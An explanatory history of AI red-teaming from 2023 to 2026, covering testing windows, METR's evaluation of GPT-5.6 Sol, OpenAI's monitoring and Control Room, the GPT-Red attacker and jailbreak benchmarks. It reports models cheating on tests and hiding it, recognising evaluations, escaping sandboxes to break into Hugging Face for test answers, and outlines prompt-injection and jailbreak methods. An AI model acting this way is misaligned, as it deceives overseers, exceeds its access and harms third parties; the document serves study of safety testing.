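Majumdar and colleagues want red teams involved from the start of a project, and they divide the work into seven stages, from inception to retirement. At inception, the team would make the builders write down what the system must never do as well as what it should do. At the design stage, it would check that the builders had included ways to monitor and correct the system, since these are harder to add later. Majumdar and colleagues want companies to track the red team's findings and check that fixes haven't caused new problems, though they don't expect companies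 to remove every risk. They warn that without this follow-up, red-teaming becomes a performance.

Someone at an early meeting about Bing Chat could have asked what people would do with a search engine that talks back. The team could have guessed, without access to GPT-4, that some users would chat with it for hours or try to upset it. But no one at that meeting could have found out that GPT-4 would help a chemist design a weapon.

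Microsoft's AI red team put more weight on attacking working systems. In January 2025 it published eight lessons from testing 100 products. It advised testers to start from what a system can do and where people will use it, and found that simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones. In one video-processing application, the team found an outdated software component that could let an attacker reach Microsoft's internal resources. Testing only the model's replies would have missed it. The lessons are Microsoft's own account of its work and don't include a count of what the team overlooked.

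In 2025 Sinha, who had helped write the critique of security theatre, joined Feffer and others in arguing that AI red teams should adopt the methods of conventional cyber red teams, such as threat emulation and rules agreed in advance. These methods would address several earlier complaints about vague goals and unclear responsibility. But threat emulation is better suited to modelling a thief or a spy than to modelling Bing Chat's first users, many of whom weren't attacking anything.

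## Short testing windows and outside testers of frontier models, 2023 to 2026

Outside experts had about six months to red-team GPT-4 before OpenAI released it. In April 2025, eight people told the Financial Times that staff and outside groups now had only days to test a new model. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary of that report, adds that the tests had become less thorough and that OpenAI was putting less time and fewer resources into reducing risks. A tester quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* said this was a time for more caution.

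Testers get whatever time remains between the day a model is ready and the day it launches. The Financial Times's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, so its launch dates depended partly on its competitors. Suppose a company plans to finish training eight weeks before launch, but training runs six weeks late. If the company keeps the launch date, testers have two weeks instead of eight.

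A company can give testers more time by letting them start on a checkpoint, a version saved before the model is finished, but the finished model may be able to do things the checkpoint couldn't. OpenAI tested checkpoints, which a former technical employee called bad practice, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The article also describes a complaint about fine-tuning, which means training a model further on specialist material. Testers do this to find out how dangerous a determined person could make the model. OpenAI had promised such tests but, according to the article, had run them only on older, less capable models.

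OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient and that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It also pointed out that no standard required fine-tuning, and said it followed best practice and documented its methods openly. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Automation is a fair answer for tests that a program can run and score, but it doesn't answer the complaint about fine-tuning, because a faster test doesn't help if the company doesn't run it on the new model. OpenAI may be right about its checkpoints, but only someone with access to both versions can verify that.

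No outside tester could postpone a launch. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, a group of internal leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

### METR and GPT-5.6 Sol

Developers also decide what outside testers may see. METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI models can do, has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. The companies have also given METR free use of their models for its research. METR has no legal right to any of this access, so a company that disliked its conclusions could stop cooperating.

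Outside testers' access has improved. For GPT-5, in the summer of 2025, METR sent OpenAI a list of questions about what it could not check by using the model. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. METR also had another AI review GPT-5's written reasoning. The review caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not doing badly on purpose.

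In June 2026 METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had supplied two versions of the model, the final one and one without its usual restrictions, along with the raw text of its reasoning. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result therefore depended on how METR counted the cheating:

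| How METR counted attempts to cheat | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares this to a scale on which a person weighs 130 pounds barefoot and over 3,000 in boots. METR didn't treat any of the three numbers as a reliable measurement, so it relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared with it. It concluded from these that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research.

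OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. METR understood that they were checking for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR still called the evaluation an excellent step forward, and thought it useful to try such arrangements before anyone made them formal.

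METR also saw the model reason about being tested. A model that recognises tests may behave better in them than in ordinary use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of 100 real tasks, but recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will see misbehaviour in 1 of 1,000 trials on average. By the rule of three, they would need about 3,000 clean trials to rule out a real rate of 1 in 100, instead of the 300 they would need if the model recognised no tests. If the model recognises every test, no number of trials will reveal the problem.

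For this reason METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved visibly. Staff had caught the model cheating and hiding what it had done, which suggested that they would also notice something worse. METR said it might worry more about a later model with fewer visible faults, since training could have taught it to avoid detection. It wrote that an ordinary test before release cannot settle the question, because doing so would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

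### Government testers and ChatGPT Agent

The British and American governments have their own testers, the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. Both work with OpenAI under voluntary agreements. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes similar work with Anthropic.

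The British institute had one of the longest windows on record for an outside red team. It began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that the institute received unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, models with some restrictions removed, OpenAI's internal rules on biological misuse, and the reasoning of the programs that monitor users. OpenAI also agreed not to ban the testers' accounts and switched off some safeguards so they could attack others separately.

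The two teams met about once a week. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked it again. These rounds produced more than a dozen detailed reports of flaws. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which work for most requests in a domain. By the end, developing one took sophisticated techniques and set off so many alarms that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before they finished.

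This is OpenAI's account, though the company reports that the institute also thought the safeguards had become much stronger. Because the work wasn't tied to one launch, a flaw the testers found too late for ChatGPT Agent could still be fixed before GPT-5. OpenAI wrote that ongoing work of this kind can be more valuable than a single evaluation before release.

CAISI red-teamed ChatGPT Agent, by contrast, after its release, though it had used early access to learn how the system was built. The product can use websites and other computer systems on a person's behalf, including sites where the person has logged in. CAISI found two new flaws that, under certain conditions, could have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites.

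At first CAISI thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections blocked them. After more analysis, it combined them with a prompt injection to create an attack that worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

The repair delay was therefore extremely short, but the flaws had already reached users. OpenAI dates the collaboration to July, the month of the release, so the exposure probably lasted weeks at most. It did not report any use of the flaws by criminals. It also did not say how long the early access lasted, so its account doesn't show whether CAISI could have found the flaws before the launch. A short window can also lead testers to underestimate what they find. CAISI at first thought the two bugs were harmless, and would have reported them that way if it had had to stop after its first analysis.

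### What happens during a six-month test

Models now improve a great deal in six months, which complicates the simple remedy of giving every tester that long again. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) estimates that time horizons on its tasks, which are mostly software, double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow by a factor of 2<sup>*m*/3.6</sup> over *m* months. This means growth of about 5% in a week, a factor of 3.2 in six months and a factor of 10 in a year.

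The exact rate is uncertain. In January, METR (2026) estimated the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or 4.3 months, with a range starting at 107 days. The November figure, about 110 days, falls just within that range, so it doesn't by itself prove that progress has sped up. Even with a doubling time of 4.3 months, time horizons would grow by a factor of 2.6 during a six-month test.

A developer can reasonably object that a model held back for six months would be out of date when it reached customers. Peter Neumann made a similar complaint about the Orange Book's slow evaluations. But rapid progress is also a reason to test more, because a newer model may have abilities that nobody tested in the old one. A one-week test hardly delays the developer, but it leaves testers little time to try a second idea when the first attack fails.

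Better models also make tests take longer to prepare. METR found that public models could handle new, harder tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. If the trend continues for a year, that figure will be about 270 hours, and evaluators who want to time a person on one such task will have to pay for nearly seven weeks of work. They could do this before the model arrives, but only if they guessed correctly how capable it would be.

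Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that these figures greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. METR's tasks mostly have answers that a computer can mark right or wrong, while real work is messier. Naam points to internal data from OpenAI and Google, where models handled much shorter tasks. At OpenAI, the length of task that models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than projections from METR's chart implied.

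That is a strong objection to using the chart to predict when AI will replace researchers, but it is weaker for the dangers that red teams usually look for. A computer can check whether a break-in succeeded, much as it can check METR's tasks, so progress on such tasks may be a fair guide to progress in hacking.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's models did harm during a test, whereas the argument about testing windows assumes that a model does no harm until its release. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agent reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services use. The company found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models and datasets.

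Five days later OpenAI (2026) said that the intruder was a combination of its own models. The company had been measuring their hacking ability in a closed environment, with their usual refusals reduced. The models found a way out to the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. Security teams at both companies noticed the activity, and Hugging Face stopped it on its own systems.

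On 26 June, less than three weeks before Hugging Face's announcement, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that broke into Hugging Face, stole test answers. METR, an external evaluator, was measuring the model's ability rather than looking for a danger to other companies. OpenAI had also seen cheating. Either nobody had time to use these observations to build a stronger test environment, or nobody thought it urgent.

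Capability evaluations normally involve reducing a model's refusals, but this makes the tests more dangerous as models improve. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments at least three times in three weeks.

OpenAI never intended to release one of the models involved, an internal research prototype more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a red team that waited for a release would never have tested it.

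### Why a check at release comes too late

Developers often use a new model for their own work before the public can, which is called internal deployment. OpenAI's staff can give a model access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. A model that misbehaves with this access could leak secrets or damage the systems the company uses to train later models, even if customers never see it.

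Exposure should therefore be counted from the first use inside the company. The hypothetical product in the first section of this history had a flaw from month 0, reached users in month 18 and was fixed in month 20, so users were exposed for two months. If the company's own staff had used it from month 10, they would have been exposed for ten months. A test in month 17 would have come just before the public release, but seven months after staff began using the product.

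OpenAI's 2025 policy already covered this danger. It required safeguards during development, regardless of release plans, for any model with a "Critical" level of dangerous ability, the policy's highest. But OpenAI did not decide until 7 August 2026, after the July break-in, that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached that level in cybersecurity.

On 18 August OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while staff strengthened and red-teamed the research environments. Its largest planned training run remained on hold while it tried smaller ones. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting its safety policy, most of which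 dated from 2023, and that it denied it was only reacting to the July incident.

Before the incident, OpenAI mainly monitored internal deployments and the main training runs, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. The new system starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity as it writes each piece of a word. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful programs, which examine what the model did and why. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. In the most serious cases, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can prove within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

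On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, where it contacted an outside chatbot. A monitoring model detected this, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, then resumed on 1 October with them disconnected from the internet. August's red-teamed environment still had a security flaw, but this time OpenAI's account includes no break-in at another company.

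### Reviews at each stage

On 18 November OpenAI described its checks for the whole life of a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides them into three stages:

- During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, train without a live connection to the internet.
- In internal deployment, a model needs wider access to be useful, so OpenAI relies more on testing its behaviour and monitoring it closely. It watches for attempts to get around security limits or send data to unauthorised places.
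- In external deployment, OpenAI also has to protect against misuse by a very large number of customers.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI also requires safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for the next step. Staff must supply stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. OpenAI accepts that this will slow its releases.

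It has also built a central switch called Control Room. Each research job has its own identity, and the system that runs the model checks that Control Room permits the job before producing any output. If someone has stopped the job, the system produces none. The monitoring model can also stop a job. Stopping takes up to 35 seconds because the system stores earlier permissions briefly. If Control Room breaks down, frontier research stops until the switch works again.

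Thirty-five seconds is much shorter than the hour the August rules allowed for an alert and a decision. But the switch helps only after a person or a monitor has noticed the problem. It can shorten the repair delay, while the discovery delay still depends on how well OpenAI understands what its models are doing.

Business Standard describes a wider move by developers towards testing models throughout development instead of relying on a final check, but notes that most testing still happens inside the companies. The Next Web doubts that OpenAI's restraint will survive commercial pressure. In its defence, OpenAI can say that it has paused twice, and that both pauses delayed work on its most valuable models. Critics can reply that both pauses followed an escape, and that the company chose when each one began and what would justify ending it.

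### What the laws require, and when

When the Financial Times published its report in April 2025, no binding international rules required safety tests of AI models. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies to evaluate and attack their own models if the models are capable enough to pose what the law calls a systemic risk. Companies can comply by following a voluntary code of practice, whose signatories agree to use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a suitable evaluator.

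American states have passed their own laws. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) sets out what New York will require from January 2027 of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes the first state law to require independent audits. At the federal level, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump in September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) gives the accord's first deadlines.

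| Rule | Status | Main duties for large developers | When they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Applies since August 2025 | Evaluate models, including by adversarial testing, and reduce systemic risks | Throughout a model's life |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Report on each model's safety; use outside evaluators in most cases | Before release, with regular reviews afterwards |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report on new models; report serious incidents | By release for new models; within 15 days for most incidents |
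| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents | Within 72 hours for incidents |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from January 2027 | Undergo independent audits | Every year from 2028 |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Form an internal safety team; hire outside auditors | By 31 December 2026 |

Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed under the EU rules to review its safety reports for its most capable models at least every six months. It must also revise a report if further training or a new use makes the model riskier. Without that second duty, six months would be a long interval, since METR's trend implies that models' time horizons would triple between reviews and grow tenfold between two annual audits in Illinois.

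California's SB 53 comes closest to addressing the problem that the Hugging Face incident exposed. It requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Officials can learn of a risk from a summary, but sending one doesn't ensure that an outside tester is present when a model first gets access to tools. None of the American rules lets such a tester postpone a release. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the market, but only after the model has been released.

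Supporters of audits can answer that an auditor needn't test every model, because checking whether the company follows its own procedures may reveal a broken one before a dangerous model gets through. That is plausible for questions such as whether staff answered an alert in time, but less plausible when a rule requires a judgement about the model itself.

Seth and Sankarapu (May 2026) describe a gap between what the rules require evaluators to verify and what behavioural tests can establish. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote for the European and Californian rules, defines loss of control to include a model evading its developer's controls. A tester can report that a model did not do this in 5,000 trials, but a regulator wants to know whether it would do so in use, perhaps after detecting that it is not being monitored. The limits Kaur describes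 on what clean results can show apply even when a model behaves the same way in tests and in real work. CSET, reporting on a workshop of testers from government, industry and universities, likewise called red-teaming a snapshot of a model, not an assurance of safety.

### Evaluators inside the company

Evidence about how a company trained a model could help close this gap. After the Hugging Face incident, METR set out what independent investigators would need. According to The Decoder, they would need the ability to run every model involved, complete records of what the models did, interviews with staff, and permission to search the training data for similar incidents. Investigators might also retrain a model without some of the data to see whether the bad behaviour disappears. They could not do any of this in a few days before a launch.

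OpenAI agreed to part of this on 16 November 2026, when it signed agreements with the outside groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their first assessments cover training and internal use. Depending on the task, the groups may see source code, training data, checkpoints and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers responsible.

Apollo is sending six people for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded a model for working against its developers, whether strong red-teaming can provoke it to do so, whether it has tried to during internal use, and whether its reasoning would reveal such behavior. Only the second is a conventional red-team question, and answering the others requires records that an outsider with only query access cannot see.

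OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learned only by talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it, but it can tell readers if OpenAI refuses. METR had weaker protection in June, when OpenAI could legally have blocked some conclusions.

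The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups but thought OpenAI had retreated from a pledge its chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. Altman made the pledge after Anthropic made a similar one. OpenAI says the new agreements fulfill its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz found that plausible, but hoped the pilot would lead to the fuller access Altman had promised.

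Anthropic has also limited what outsiders can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* drew on the company's internal data, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said publishing it could speed up other developers. That may well be true, but readers then have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see.

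## Automated attackers inside the training process, 2022 to 2026

Outside testers depend on a developer for time and access, even when they work inside the company. A developer can avoid some of the delay this causes by including an automated attacker in the training process, which trains the model against new attacks as they are generated. Mądry's team did this in 2017 with image classifiers, for which the attacker could be a short calculation. Attacking a language model requires convincing text, and at first only people wrote that well.

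### Models that write tests for other models

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues at DeepMind tried to replace human testers with a language model. The model wrote questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier flagged the offensive replies. With no special training, the attacking model wrote half a million questions. Only 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply, but that gave the team more than 18,000 failures to study.

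The team then trained the question writer by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the chatbot's reply was offensive. Its success rate rose above 40%, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible worked so well. A chatbot trained against this attacker would have learned to handle little besides questions about invisibility.

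OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes the same difficulty two years later: automated attackers tended either to repeat known attacks or to produce new ones that failed. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, had a model generate many different goals, each with its own way of scoring success, and also rewarded the attacker for variety. Separate scoring matters for prompt injection because an intruder may want anything from a stolen file to a reply in the wrong language, and no single classifier recognises all of these. By December 2025 OpenAI was using a trained attacker on a real product, the agent in its Atlas browser. According to *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI aimed to patch flaws before anyone exploited them.

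### How GPT-Red trains

In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a model that it had trained to attack other models, mainly by prompt injection. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, explain that it learned by self-play, in which an attacker and several defenders train at the same time. When the defenders improve, the attacker has to find something new, and its new attacks then give the defenders harder practice. One round goes roughly like this:

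1. The training program picks a task, a set of files and a defender model. The task might be to search a user's email or repair some code.
2. It picks a place where an outsider could plausibly put text, such as a web page or the body of an email, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender send out private data.
3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, looks at what happened and revises it. It then submits a final version.
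4. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, and the attacker gets no reward for it.
5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender carries on with its task.
6. The program scores both sides and adjusts each model towards whatever earned it a higher reward.

The attacker earns its reward by achieving the goal. The defender has to ignore the planted instruction and finish the user's task. Without the second condition, the defender could protect itself by refusing to open any email, which would make it useless.

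To keep the attacks realistic, the rules let the attacker change one result that the defender receives from a tool, or a few unimportant files, but not the user's own instructions. The attacker also has advantages that a criminal attacking a commercial product would seldom get. It can practise on the defender, and it sometimes sees a full record of what the defender did and the probabilities the defender gave to each word.

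The settings are simulated, and OpenAI made most of them from tasks it already used to train its models in browsing, office work and coding. When its developers add a new kind of task to training, they can turn it into a red-team exercise at about the same time. This is the most direct attempt so far to remove the start delay for skills that nobody can test on paper.

With only one defender to beat, early versions of the attacker often settled on a narrow type of attack, as DeepMind's question writer had. OpenAI's researchers therefore gave it many defenders with different weaknesses. In one trial with nine defenders, they took the attacks that had worked on one of them and tried them on the other eight. Some failed, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses.

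Training the attacker took about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on one of its main products. GPT-5.6 was not among the defenders, but OpenAI used the finished attacker to write prompt injections for GPT-5.6's training. It had used weaker predecessors the same way for several earlier models.

### How much GPT-5.6 gained

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people by rerunning a 2025 public contest in which human red-teamers had attacked GPT-5.1. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the people in 13%. Some of that lead came from testing draft attacks before submitting them. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it had to submit an attack untested, and much better when it could practise on the target first.

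GPT-Red also successfully attacked a real system, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the flaws, but new safeguards were still in testing when it announced the result.

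MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* says the attacker is not good at using images or at attacks that develop over a conversation, which human attackers manage easily. Bing Chat's failures in 2023 appeared in long conversations.

OpenAI mainly wanted to make GPT-5.6 harder to attack. The figures below come from different tests, so only numbers in the same row can be compared.

| Attacks | Success against an older model | Success against GPT-5.6 |
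|---|---|---|
| Text that imitates the model's own reasoning | 94.8% (GPT-5.1) | 4.1% |
| A selection of GPT-Red's strongest attacks | More than 90% (GPT-5) | Less than 23% |
| Fresh attacks by GPT-Red in the contest's scenarios | Higher for each earlier model tested | Less than 4% |
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, typed in by the user | Not comparable | 0.05% |

These are large gains, and OpenAI says they did not make the model less capable or more inclined to refuse harmless requests. But GPT-Red supplied both the training attacks and most of the test attacks. Wallace and colleagues made the test harder by keeping the strongest attacks and whole categories of task out of training. On these withheld attacks and tasks, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks. They also replayed the attacks that people had written for the 2025 contest. None worked, but this is weaker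 evidence because nobody had designed those attacks for GPT-5.6. Milad Nasr, whose group had broken twelve defences by adapting its attacks to each one, is among GPT-Red's creators.

The rates are also per attempt. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance, an attacker with 50 attempts would succeed at least once 87% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI ran this test without the other protections its products have, so the true figure could be much lower, though it would still be higher than 4% for anyone who keeps trying.

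### Who found the new attack first

OpenAI's researchers said GPT-Red had found a type of attack they had not seen before. Many models write out their reasoning before they act. The attack inserts text that resembles this reasoning, so the model treats the attacker's conclusion as its own.

After the claim appeared, a team unconnected to OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that it had devised a very similar attack at around the same time. The team's attack was part of a winning entry in a contest OpenAI launched in August 2025 to find flaws in one of its open models. OpenAI replied that GPT-Red had found its attack before the other team first mentioned theirs in a blog post. OpenAI also amended its paper, in which Wallace and colleagues now credit Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell with discovering the attack concurrently.

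OpenAI's reply compares the date of a private discovery with the date of a public post, so it doesn't settle who had the idea first. The two discoveries came close together, which matters more to the question of delay. A few outsiders, without a training run on that scale, found what OpenAI presented as a leading example of its attacker's originality. A criminal might have found it too, and about 95% of such attacks succeeded against GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025.

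### Jailbreaks for $58

GPT-Red has had less training in jailbreaks than in prompt injection. FAR.AI, a non-profit in Berkeley, tested jailbreaks on four companies' leading models in the summer of 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) assembled 67 techniques, mostly adapted from research papers, public code and online forums. Some wrap a harmful request in a story or a document, some claim false authority, and others disguise the wording. They can be combined in more than 100 million ways.

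A program put together 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed another 500. The team tried them on 360 harmful requests in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. To save money, it dropped any combination that did badly on a small sample. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area.

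| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure for each of the last two models is a statistical estimate, not the amount FAR.AI spent. It is the least that an attacker using the same method would probably have to spend to find a universal jailbreak of this kind, if one exists.

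More than three quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal. The expert had not designed them for any particular model, and most of their ingredients were public. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) says that anyone could find the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks by searching for about fifteen minutes, and that other developers already use defences against all the types of attack that worked. The delay in these cases was in applying known defences. The ten universal biology jailbreaks that the expert had found in Grok 4.3 no longer worked on Grok 4.5, but the newer model was about as weak or weaker in the other four areas.

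Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that the ranking is not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because jailbreaks differ in severity. The objection is fair. The graders checked that replies were specific and usable in form, but not that the instructions would work, so a confident but wrong answer to a would-be poisoner could still pass.

### Why known techniques give only a floor

FAR.AI's test can prove that a model is easy to break, but not that it is hard to break, because a model that passes has only withstood the attacks in the test. If 1,000 random combinations include no universal jailbreak, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of all combinations are universal jailbreaks. Out of 100 million combinations, that could still be as many as 300,000.

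Timm and colleagues also left out every method that revises an attack in response to the target's replies. Such methods work best against well-defended models but cost more to run. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had published one in February 2026 that it says can generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

In testing before GPT-5.6's launch, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, some of them within hours, according to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's account. OpenAI reproduced and blocked those attacks, but AISI expected further red-teaming to turn up similar ones. FAR.AI then tested the released model and found nothing. The two results are compatible because FAR.AI's program, unlike AISI's experts, could not adapt its attacks.

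OpenAI had also run its own automated search for universal jailbreaks. Its safety document for the model, *GPT-5.6*, reports that the search used more than 700,000 hours of processor time, or about 80 years on a single processor. A few human experts with good access still found something the search had missed.

### Expert hours and public contests

AISI measures safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. A tester broke the older one in ten minutes with a publicly known method. The newer one took more than seven hours and a new method, about 40 times the effort. Both figures are for biological misuse, which developers guard against more heavily than almost anything else.

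This is the best evidence that defenders are gaining ground, but it covers one well-guarded area. AISI often found it much easier to develop jailbreaks for other kinds of misuse, and it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that in 2026 AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that made GPT-5.5 assist with cyberattacks. An expert can put in seven hours in a single working day. AISI thought a novice would need far longer, though, and a novice who sets off alarms for days may lose the account before succeeding.

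A company can't rely on its next model being safer just because it is more capable. AISI compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attack in a public contest, and capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Effort spent on safeguards seemed to matter much more. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's work, also credits engineering investment for the gains in resistance. Resistance can also fall from one model to the next. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. In November, OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 found that resistance had slipped, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI's adjustments only partly made up for this.

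The contest data came from Gray Swan, a security start-up that pays members of the public to attack AI agents, which gives them a reason to keep adapting. *Security challenges in AI agent deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 agents in the company's 2025 contest, and more than 60,000 succeeded, or about one in 30. Gray Swan also ran the contest that OpenAI later used to compare GPT-Red with people. Like bug bounties, such contests usually involve products that are already on sale.

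### Repairing faster instead

If experts can always find a jailbreak within hours, a developer might do better to detect and block each one quickly than to search for all of them before release. Peng, Michael and colleagues tested this idea in *Rapid Response* (2024). They had a language model write many variations on one example of each type of jailbreak, then trained a filter on them. Their best filter cut the success rate of similar attacks more than 240-fold and the success rate of less similar variants more than 15-fold.

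Developers now combine filters like this with monitoring and with bounties for people who report jailbreaks. OpenAI says it reproduces each reported jailbreak, blocks it and tests again, and keeps its automated search running after release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar approach inside the company, after a model for long tasks behaved badly in ways the company's tests had missed. Only a limited group of staff had access to the model, so OpenAI could pause access, write new tests and add monitoring before restoring it.

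Developers can fix a weakness quickly only if someone notices the attack and reports it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave complains of inconsistent reporting channels, secrecy agreements and companies that dispute how serious a finding is. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers and has better contacts than most researchers. People without such contacts may not report a jailbreak, since looking for one usually breaks the developer's terms of use.

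Someone also has to check the repair. After AISI broke through GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but The Decoder reports that a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version. A developer that releases a model's parameters for anyone to download can't repair the copies people have already downloaded.

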